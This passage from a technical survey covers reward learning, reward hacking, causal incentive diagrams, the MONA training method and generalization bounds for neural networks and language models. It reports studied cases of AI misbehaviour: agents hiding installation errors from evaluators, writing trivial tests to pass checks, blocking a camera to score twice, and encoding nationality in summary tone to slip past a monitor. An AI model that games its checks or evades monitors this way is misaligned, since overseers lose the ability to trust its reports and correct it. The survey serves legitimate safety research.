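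According to Lambert, no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. He helped build Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two of the models that then made it popular, so he knows this history well but is not neutral about it. DPO has reached at least the third step of the adoption scale. It is harder to tell whether companies with closed models use it, because they don't publish their full training methods.

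### Preferences and checkable rewards in 2026

The most active area of post-training is now training on tasks whose results can be checked, rather than RLHF or DPO. Lambert and his co-workers named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and it does not require a model of human preferences.

Their Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for instruction tuning, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then gave checkable tasks a much larger role in its R1 model. Even so, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026 a single experiment on how to scale such training could use 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours.

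Preferences still matter in newer training methods. DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 combined problems with checkable answers and reward models trained on preferences. Several developers now train specialist models and then have one final model learn from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Lambert describes RLHF as one component among several, used for style and other qualities that are hard to measure. He also finds that reinforcement learning methods keep outperforming simpler ones such as DPO, though he says the reasons are poorly understood.

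Much of what people want from a safe model falls on the preference side of this division, because nobody has written a program that reliably checks whether an answer is honest or a refusal is sensible.

### Which rewards the data leave open

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell noticed can remain no matter how much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, and when that ambiguity affects what a machine does.

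Some of the ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless. If a reward model added 5 to the score of every answer to one question, no comparison between those answers would change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy wouldn't change either, which is why the normalizing term Z could drop out of their derivation. But an operator who used the score to decide whether an answer was good enough to publish would be relying on an arbitrary number.

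In other cases the doubt matters a lot. Suppose the woman who always goes to the beach could also have gone to a museum. Her behaviour shows that she likes the beach at least as much as home or the museum, but not how she ranks the other two. If the beach closes, a machine that has watched her for a thousand days still has to guess where to take her.

Asking her to compare home with the museum would settle the order. How much more she values one than the other is harder to establish, because the answer depends on how erratic people's choices are. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, choosing one option 73% of the time means a difference in reward of 1. If people are twice as erratic as the formula assumes, the same 73% means a difference of 2. A machine needs the size of such differences to weigh a small chance of serious harm against a likely convenience.

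### When a proxy reward can be hacked

A learned reward is a proxy for what people really want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They found that this condition is extremely demanding. Across all policies, including those that act at random, it holds only if the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

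A cleaning robot illustrates the problem. Its true reward is 2 for cleaning the kitchen all day, 1 for cleaning the hall and 0 for standing idle. The proxy reward is 1 for cleaning either room and 0 for idling. This simplification is harmless if the robot must do one thing all day, because every change that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward.

The robot can also divide its day between activities. If it spends 60% of its time in the kitchen and 40% idle, the proxy reward is 0.6 and the true reward is 1.2. If it switches to 70% in the hall and 30% idle, the proxy reward rises to 0.7 while the true reward falls to 0.7. The rewards of a mixed day are weighted averages, so whenever two rewards assign different relative values to activities, some change in the mixture can raise one and lower the other.

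The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training would lead to it or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist if the machine can choose from only a finite set of policies.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the cleaning robot's base policy is to spend 60% of its time cleaning the kitchen and 40% idle, it can maximize the proxy by cleaning the hall all day, which lowers the true reward from 1.2 to 1. If the base policy is 40% kitchen and 60% idle, the true reward starts at 0.8, and every policy that maximizes the proxy raises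 it. This definition also suits RLHF, where the drift penalty already measures distance from a starting model.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The standard analysis of RLHF assumes that the people who compare behaviours see everything relevant, but someone evaluating an AI agent may see only its final report or part of a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), at Berkeley and the University of Amsterdam, studied this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce at least one of two faults: deceptive inflation, where the model makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification, where it goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression.

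Suppose an agent has to install a program, and a successful installation is worth 10 to the evaluator and a failed one nothing. The evaluator sees only the log and believes that a log without errors means success nine times in ten, so she values a clean log at 9. If the installation fails, the agent scores 0 by leaving the error visible and 9 by hiding it. Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though she would never have asked for that. Overjustification can arise if she instead tends to doubt work she can't see. The agent may then gain by spending time on visible checks that she would consider a waste if she knew the job was done.

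More comparisons from the same evaluator would only teach the model more precisely what impresses her. Lang and colleagues ask whether it helps to account for what she could see when fitting the reward. Sometimes this recovers the true reward up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several rewards fit her answers equally well, so her answers cannot determine which one is true.

Checkable rewards avoid the evaluator's limited view but not the underlying problem, since a test also sees only part of what an agent does.

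### The dispute over RLHF's effect on safety

RLHF helped make models do what users ask, which also made them easier to sell. Critics argue that this work by safety researchers sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and commenters argued about it at length.

Christiano never regarded RLHF as a complete solution. He expected it to struggle once people could no longer judge the consequences of a model's actions, or if a model behaved well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to remove that obstacle so that researchers could work on the harder problems. Several proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as having two AI systems debate in front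 of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF.

He also doubts that RLHF mattered much commercially at that point. He thinks imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up.

Christiano's main critic in the comments attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimates that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic puts total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion is 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano is prepared to accept. His rough guess is that an increase of this size would bring AI with general human-level abilities one or two weeks closer. The critic's rough guess is 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

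The evidence they discuss is weak. In 2022, OpenAI released two similar models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano considers the difference between them real but modest, though other commenters point out that their training data may also have differed. The critic cites Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved erratically in public. One outside guess is that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, but others reply that it may simply have been badly trained.

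Lambert's later account supports the critic on the value of RLHF. He calls it the technique that made ChatGPT's success possible, and reports that attempts to replace it with limited instruction tuning repeatedly fell short. He also says that training on checkable rewards builds heavily on RLHF's methods and infrastructure. If so, RLHF continued to affect capabilities well after ChatGPT, and an estimate of its effect based on ChatGPT alone is too low.

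Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. The work of Lang and colleagues gives this objection some support. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their evaluators, which researchers need in order to study the problem.

One commenter argues that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rightly objects that doing something sooner also counts, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. But developing RLHF sooner brings forward both the commercial race and the chance to study RLHF's failures. Which matters more depends on how well researchers used the extra time, and the participants' guesses about weeks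 of acceleration don't measure that.

University researchers deserve only part of the credit or blame. They had published the basic loop by 2012, but OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with deep networks, and OpenAI turned it into a product. DPO is more clearly a university achievement. It came after ChatGPT, so it can't have caused the surge of investment, but it made preference training practical for groups that could not run the full RLHF process.

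## Causal incentive analysis: reading an agent's incentives from a diagram

Unlike reward learning, which is a way of finding a goal for a machine, causal incentive analysis takes the goal as given and looks for the secondary aims that follow from it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues began this line of work at DeepMind with *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). They wanted to detect, among other problems, when an agent has a reason to take control of its own reward mechanism.

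### Four incentives and how to find them

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard version of the theory. A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly influence the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node.

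The diagram contains no numbers. Calculating what an agent would do also requires a rule for how each node depends on the nodes that point to it, and probabilities for outside chance events. Many such models fit the same diagram, which limits what the diagram alone can prove.

The theory defines four incentives for diagrams with a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the theory also covers some tasks with many steps.

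| Incentive on a variable X | Meaning | What to look for in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it knew X before deciding | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X still carries information about the utility that the agent's other observations don't supply |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy would decide differently after some change in X | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting arrows from useless observations |
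| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could set X itself | A directed path from X to the utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision can affect its utility by changing X | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility |

The first test depends on whether information can flow between two nodes. A path between them is blocked if the agent knows the value of any node along it, except a node that two of the path's arrows point into. That kind of node blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something it affects. An observation is useless if every path from it to the utility is blocked, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.

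Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two incentives with a program that predicts university applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imagined population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Gender affects neither, so only the school is useful to observe. Race also has a response incentive, because a path runs from race through school to the prediction. Every optimal predictor would predict a different grade for some applicants if their race had been different, even though it never sees their race.

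Removing the school from the program's inputs removes this incentive but makes its predictions less accurate. Race then gains value of information, because the program can no longer use the school. If another input later reveals something about an applicant's race, the program will have an incentive to use that input.

### A recommender that changes its users

In a second example, about control, a recommender system chooses posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and these affect what she clicks on. A directed path therefore runs from the decision through her opinions to the utility, so the system may gain by changing her opinions.

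Her original opinions also affect her clicks, so they have value of control. But they have no instrumental control incentive, because the system can't change what she thought before it showed her anything. *Agent Incentives* added this distinction to correct the 2019 definitions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that those definitions counted events that an agent could not bring about.

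Some hypothetical numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose the user starts out moderate, varied posts keep her moderate, and polarising posts make her extreme. Her chance of clicking is as follows.

| Posts | If she is moderate | If she is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 30% | 20% |
| Polarising | 25% | 40% |

The system compares 30% for varied posts with 40% for polarising ones, so it chooses the polarising posts and polarises her. Those posts would have been the worse choice if her opinions had stayed the same.

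The formal definition isolates this effect. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

E[utility with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[utility]

Only the influence through X changes, while everything else stays as it is under the optimal policy. Here, the user still sees the polarising posts but has the moderate opinions she would have had after seeing varied posts, and the click rate falls from 40% to 25%.

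Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if the incentive is present in at least one model that fits the diagram. If extreme and moderate users clicked equally often, a designer who didn't know this would still draw the same arrows, but the system would gain nothing by changing opinions. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, whereas the absence of a path rules it out in every model that fits the diagram. The diagram also doesn't show how much changing opinions would raise clicks.

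A system can have an incentive to influence users without manipulating them. If extreme users clicked on polarising posts only 28% of the time, the best system would show varied posts and leave opinions alone. Clicks would still fall to 20% if the user became extreme, so the system would have a reason to keep opinions as they are, and the definition counts that as an incentive.

Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions no longer affects the system's score, which removes the path from the diagram. In the example, the system now compares 30% with 25% and chooses varied posts. The operator's click rate falls from 40% to 30%, a considerable loss for a company that sells advertising.

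The redesign depends on the prediction model. If the model is trained on data from users whom earlier posts have influenced, its predictions may again include the benefit of manipulation. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts shown individually. The system still gains from higher predicted clicks, so it may find posts that the model overrates, as with any learned reward. It can also still change people's opinions by accident.

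### Leaving out the delicate parts

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the recommender's redesign into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. An agent trained with their method gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates this credit by replacing the actual state of the delicate part with the state it would have had under some default action.

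In a toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river to get past. The new objective calculates reward as if the person stays where he was whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

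The method is harder to apply outside a simulator. Except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't measure the quantity it uses, because the calculation combines a world in which the agent acted with one in which it took the default action. The designer therefore has to make further assumptions or use an approximation, such as freezing the delicate part in its current state.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three approximations on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three approximations slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because users kept seeing the same topics.

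Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability seems hard to prove. For example, if the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise him, a recommender will radicalise him even if it has no incentive to change his politics.

### Learning about an agent from its choices

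All of this assumes that the diagram is correct. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers algorithms for deriving it from experiments. They rely on the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. For example, if a recommender stops showing polarising posts once those posts no longer bring clicks, this is evidence that it pursues clicks. One algorithm infers the causal relationships from such experiments, another identifies the decisions and utilities, and a third helps researchers check an existing diagram. The experimenter still has to choose the variables and be able to change them, which is much easier in a simulation than in a product with millions of users.

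In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt later proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a machine will fail today. An experimenter tells the agent that he will break the machine with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. If the natural chance of failure is p, the total chance is m + (1 − m)p, and the best guess switches from "no failure" to "failure" when this total reaches 50%. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. By asking about many such mixtures, the experimenter can almost always recover the whole causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly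 worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as prediction. That excludes the recommender, whose posts change its users. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed this restriction for a different class of agents, which can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. If such an agent always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine the probability P of each result of each action to within

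√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method again makes the agent choose between two goals, such as getting at most k successes or more than k from 100 pulls of a lever. A competent agent will switch from one goal to the other when k is near the number of successes it should expect.

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points if n is 11 and 7 percentage points if n is 101. If the event has a 1% chance and n is 101, the error could be 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned about a rare disaster, which may be what a safety engineer most wants to know about. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model.

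The earlier theorems assume that the agent sees the complete state of a finite environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment. These theorems may eventually help people find out, without examining an AI system's weights, what it predicts will happen. They also interest people who want to build more capable systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this kind as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work.

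Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. If a model can do each half of a job reliably but often fails to finish the whole job, the failure may come from a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of skill. Across four tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

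*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that it is difficult to separate unwillingness from inability. The study also used probes, which are simple programs for reading information about the goal from a model's internal values. Its agent coped well with changes to the task that kept the difficulty the same, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. This makes it risky to assume, as a causal influence diagram does, that a language model has one fixed utility and pursues it optimally.

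### MONA: training without long-range rewards

*MONA* is the closest this line of work has come to a training method for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, designed it to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a check now to cheat later, even if no human could recognise the cheating.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its immediate reward and for the rewards that follow later. The agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

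r(s, a) + E[later rewards]

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. The overseer must judge this before seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

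Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing and passing tests.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote much better code, as judged by hidden tests.
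- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.
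- **Blocking a camera.** A simple agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The ordinary agent learned to do this and the MONA agent didn't.

The language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. The experiments demonstrate the mechanism convincingly, but their setup is very different from that of an agent that works for hours.

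In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, checked the camera result against data DeepMind had released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this to too little training. His runs had at most 3,072 steps, while the original ones had about a million, so they are weak evidence of how well a learned overseer could work.

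MONA's main drawback is that it prevents an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. They advise against training today's systems with MONA because they think the harm those systems can do is still too limited to justify losing such strategies. The method also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers.

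### What MONA owes to the diagrams

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove their main theoretical claim. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through all later states and rewards to the agent's utility. In the diagram for MONA, the utility for an action contains only that action's reward and approval, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking.

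The diagram also helps explain why one version of the loan experiment failed. In that version, the overseer based its approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. In the diagram, this version adds a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval. A designer who drew this path could have spotted the danger before training.

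MONA also had other precursors. Paul Christiano had proposed agents guided by an overseer's approval in 2014, and other researchers had already rewarded language models for individual steps of their reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues say that the redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* can count as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. They also thank Everitt for conversations about applying the diagrams to their work, which suggests that the diagrams may have come in after the basic idea. But their lead author had worked on path-specific objectives, so the earlier research probably influenced him in ways that citations can't show. The diagrams clearly contributed to the explanation of why MONA works, and perhaps to the method itself.

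### Drawing the diagram for a language model

An arrow in a diagram means only that one variable may influence another, while a missing arrow means there is no such influence. Every proof of safety relies on missing arrows. Everitt and colleagues accept that the causal relationships must be known, but argue that they often follow from the designer's choices. This is reasonable for the source of a reward, which the designer controls, but much less so for the effect of a post on someone's opinions. The diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

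Language models add a more basic difficulty, because nobody supplies a list of their decisions and utilities. One could treat each word, each message or each call to another program as a decision. MONA's designers have to choose what counts as one step, because the method prevents only cheating that takes more than one. If a step is too large, the agent can do serious harm within it.

The utility is even harder to identify. A model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives, and then receives instructions from a user. A diagram of the training process can show which behaviour the reward favours, but the finished model may have learned other goals. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model with such a "character" might cheat over several steps even though MONA gave it no incentive to.

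### Use by developers

Google DeepMind would be the obvious first user of these methods, since it employs many of the people who developed them. Its main technical safety team describes two years of work in Shah and Farquhar (2026), *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team reports that probes and monitoring systems are in production, but claims no production use for the world-model theorem, the measures of goal-directedness or MONA. It hopes that the first two, which it covers under causal research, will lead to practical tools, and it presents MONA as an alternative strategy it has explored. The team also says it has moved away from conceptual work towards improving current Gemini models, so adopting the causal methods may not be a priority.

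MONA is on the third step of the adoption scale because its inventors have tested it on a large language model. It has no visible use in production, and such use is less likely because its inventors advise against using it on current systems.

The diagrams have spread more easily as a language for other researchers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which connects computer science with economics, discusses the underlying models. Some of the theory would probably have appeared soon anyway. Everitt and colleagues note that in 2020, the year after the first preprint, two other groups independently proved that the test for value of information cannot be improved.

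A diagram could also support one step in a safety case. OpenAI advises hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the reasoning to the grade, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good to the grader. A longer path remains, from the reasoning through the answer to the grade, which gives the model an incentive to reason usefully. The developer would still have to show that no other path exists, such as one through an answer that repeats parts of the reasoning.

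## Generalization bounds: guarantees about data a model has not seen

A causal influence diagram can show which behaviour a reward favours, but not whether a model that did well in training will do well on new data. Generalization bounds are meant to address this by using only the training data to prove a limit on the model's error on new data.

Most of these bounds come from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same source. A typical guarantee is that the model's error on new examples stays within a stated margin of its training error (the "approximately"). The guarantee can fail if the training examples happen to be very unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most δ (the "probably").

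### Why a short description helps

The margin has to grow with the number of models that training could have chosen. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right by luck. Training picks a high-scoring setting of the weights from an enormous number of possible settings, so a perfect training score could also be luck.

For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A model that someone can write down in K bits is one of at most 2ᴷ candidates. The chance that any of them is that lucky is therefore at most 2ᴷ exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

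error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Researchers must choose the encoding used to describe models before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could assign a one-bit description to whichever model fits the data best.

A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has a K of 112 billion. With ten million documents as examples, the last term is about 62, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 6,200%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. If one million bits were enough to describe the model, the term would be about 0.19, and a training error of 5% would guarantee an error of at most about 24% on new documents. The term is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per example.

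### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that existing theory fitted neural networks badly. They replaced every label in a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes with a random one, then trained ordinary networks on the result. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels but got only 9.8% of new pictures right, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% in training but got 86% of new pictures right. Random labels made training only slightly slower. Another network learned 95% of the random labels on a million ImageNet photographs.

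Theorists had mostly rated a network by how many different labellings it could fit. That rating is the same in both runs, since only the labels changed. A bound based on it has to allow for the 90% error with random labels, so it can't guarantee anything useful with true ones. Regularization techniques, which discourage a network from fitting noise, didn't explain the difference either, because switching them off lowered accuracy on new pictures by only about three percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a useful bound must also take into account the data, the training method or the weights that training found.

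The description-length bound is vacuous for any network that has memorized random labels, as it should be, because no code can store random choices among ten labels in less than about 3.3 bits each, which is above the limit of 2.9. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description before it can be used in the bound.

Universities and Google share the credit for this experiment. Zhang was a doctoral student at MIT and Benjamin Recht a professor at Berkeley, but both did the work at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories.

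### The first bounds that were not vacuous

A year later, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated the first meaningful bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They worked at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto and used PAC-Bayes theory, which replaces the single trained network with a cloud of networks, Q, around it. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses another cloud, P, here centred on the random weights from which training starts. The theorem is

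kl(training error of Q ∥ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q∥P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

KL(Q∥P) measures how much Q differs from P, as in the drift penalty in RLHF. The lowercase kl on the left applies the same measure to two coins whose chances of landing heads equal the two error rates, so a small right-hand side forces the two rates to be close. If the network works almost as well when its weights shift a little, the weights don't have to be precise, so Q can be wide, which keeps KL(Q∥P) small.

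The networks were trained on 55,000 images to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. For one network with 471,000 weights, KL(Q∥P) was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 64 weights. This makes the right-hand side 0.094. Since the cloud's training error was 2.8%, its true error could be at most 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. For a network trained on random labels, KL(Q∥P) rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous.

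The clouds' measured error on new images was only 3% to 4%, so the bounds were about five times too high. The bounds also apply to a network that draws fresh random weights from Q each time it runs, not to the original network. Holding back some data gives a much tighter estimate of the error. For a model fixed in advance, K is zero, so 10,000 unseen examples give a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the model is. A bound from training data mainly helps explain why the network generalizes.

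### Bounds that grow with more data

Many theorists tried to improve on the old bounds by measuring how large the weights had become or how far training had moved them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as the training set grows. In their main experiment, on handwritten digits, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times the data reduces the test error by nearly two-thirds but makes the bounds at least 4.7 times as large. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches of examples.

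Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all of these bounds. It limits the gap between training error and true error for every model in a set at once. Zhang and colleagues' result had left open the possibility that this would work if the set contained only the models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples, including a simple linear classifier, in which even this smallest possible set gives a bound on the gap of at least 1 − ε, although every model in it has a true error of at most ε.

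Such a model's boundary between classes is simple on a large scale but has microscopic irregularities, which hardly affect the error on typical new data. But for each trained model, some other, equally plausible set of examples falls entirely into the irregularities, and the model misclassifies nearly all of them. A uniform bound must cover that combination of model and data, even though training on those examples would never have produced this model.

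PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these examples. The result concerns constructed cases and doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization. It helps explain why the successful bounds apply to a compressed or noisy version of the network, which may no longer have the irregularities.

### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) applied the description-length bound to models that predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To keep K small, the researchers trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random recipe turned into changes to the weights. The list and the recipe are enough to rebuild the model. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model may give the correct token a probability close to zero. To cap the loss,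 the researchers mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions.

The loss is measured in bits per token, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a loss one bit lower means twice the probability. For a model with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.1 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The model therefore provably gives the correct token at least about 11 times the probability that random guessing would, on average. The bound on how often the model's first choice is wrong was much weaker, at 96.4%. Both bounds stayed about the same for models with up to 849 million weights, although one might expect bigger models to have worse bounds.

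Compression made the models much worse. The compressed network had a loss of 10.5 bits on new text and often wrote ungrammatical text, while the same network with ordinary training had a loss of 4.4 bits. However, the bound for the ordinary network was 70.8 bits, which is vacuous.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got much further by treating each token, rather than each document, as an example. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the ordinary proof fails. But given the preceding text, the difference between the model's actual and expected loss on each token averages zero, and a standard inequality limits how far such differences can add up. A collection of text with 1.2 trillion tokens therefore supplies 1.2 trillion examples. The team used versions of Meta's published LLaMA2 models that other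 researchers had rounded to two bits per weight.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on wrong first choices |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model takes up about 140 billion bits, more than the model in the first example, but the extra term is only about 0.20 instead of 62 because n is much larger. These models also write good text.

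*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that the guarantees hold for the rounded models but may fail for the originals. This matters most for the largest model. By the same formula, the original 16-bit weights would give a term of about 0.18 for the smallest model, which still leaves a useful bound on wrong first choices, but 0.57 for the largest.

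A more serious limitation is that the token bound covers only fresh draws of the next token in passages already in the data. A user's prompt is nearly always a new passage, which the bound does not cover. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the measure is still informative because most passages could continue in many ways. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 98% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This supports the quantity but not the bounds on it, which get worse as the models grow, from 7.6 to 10.5 bits, while the larger models do better on those tasks.

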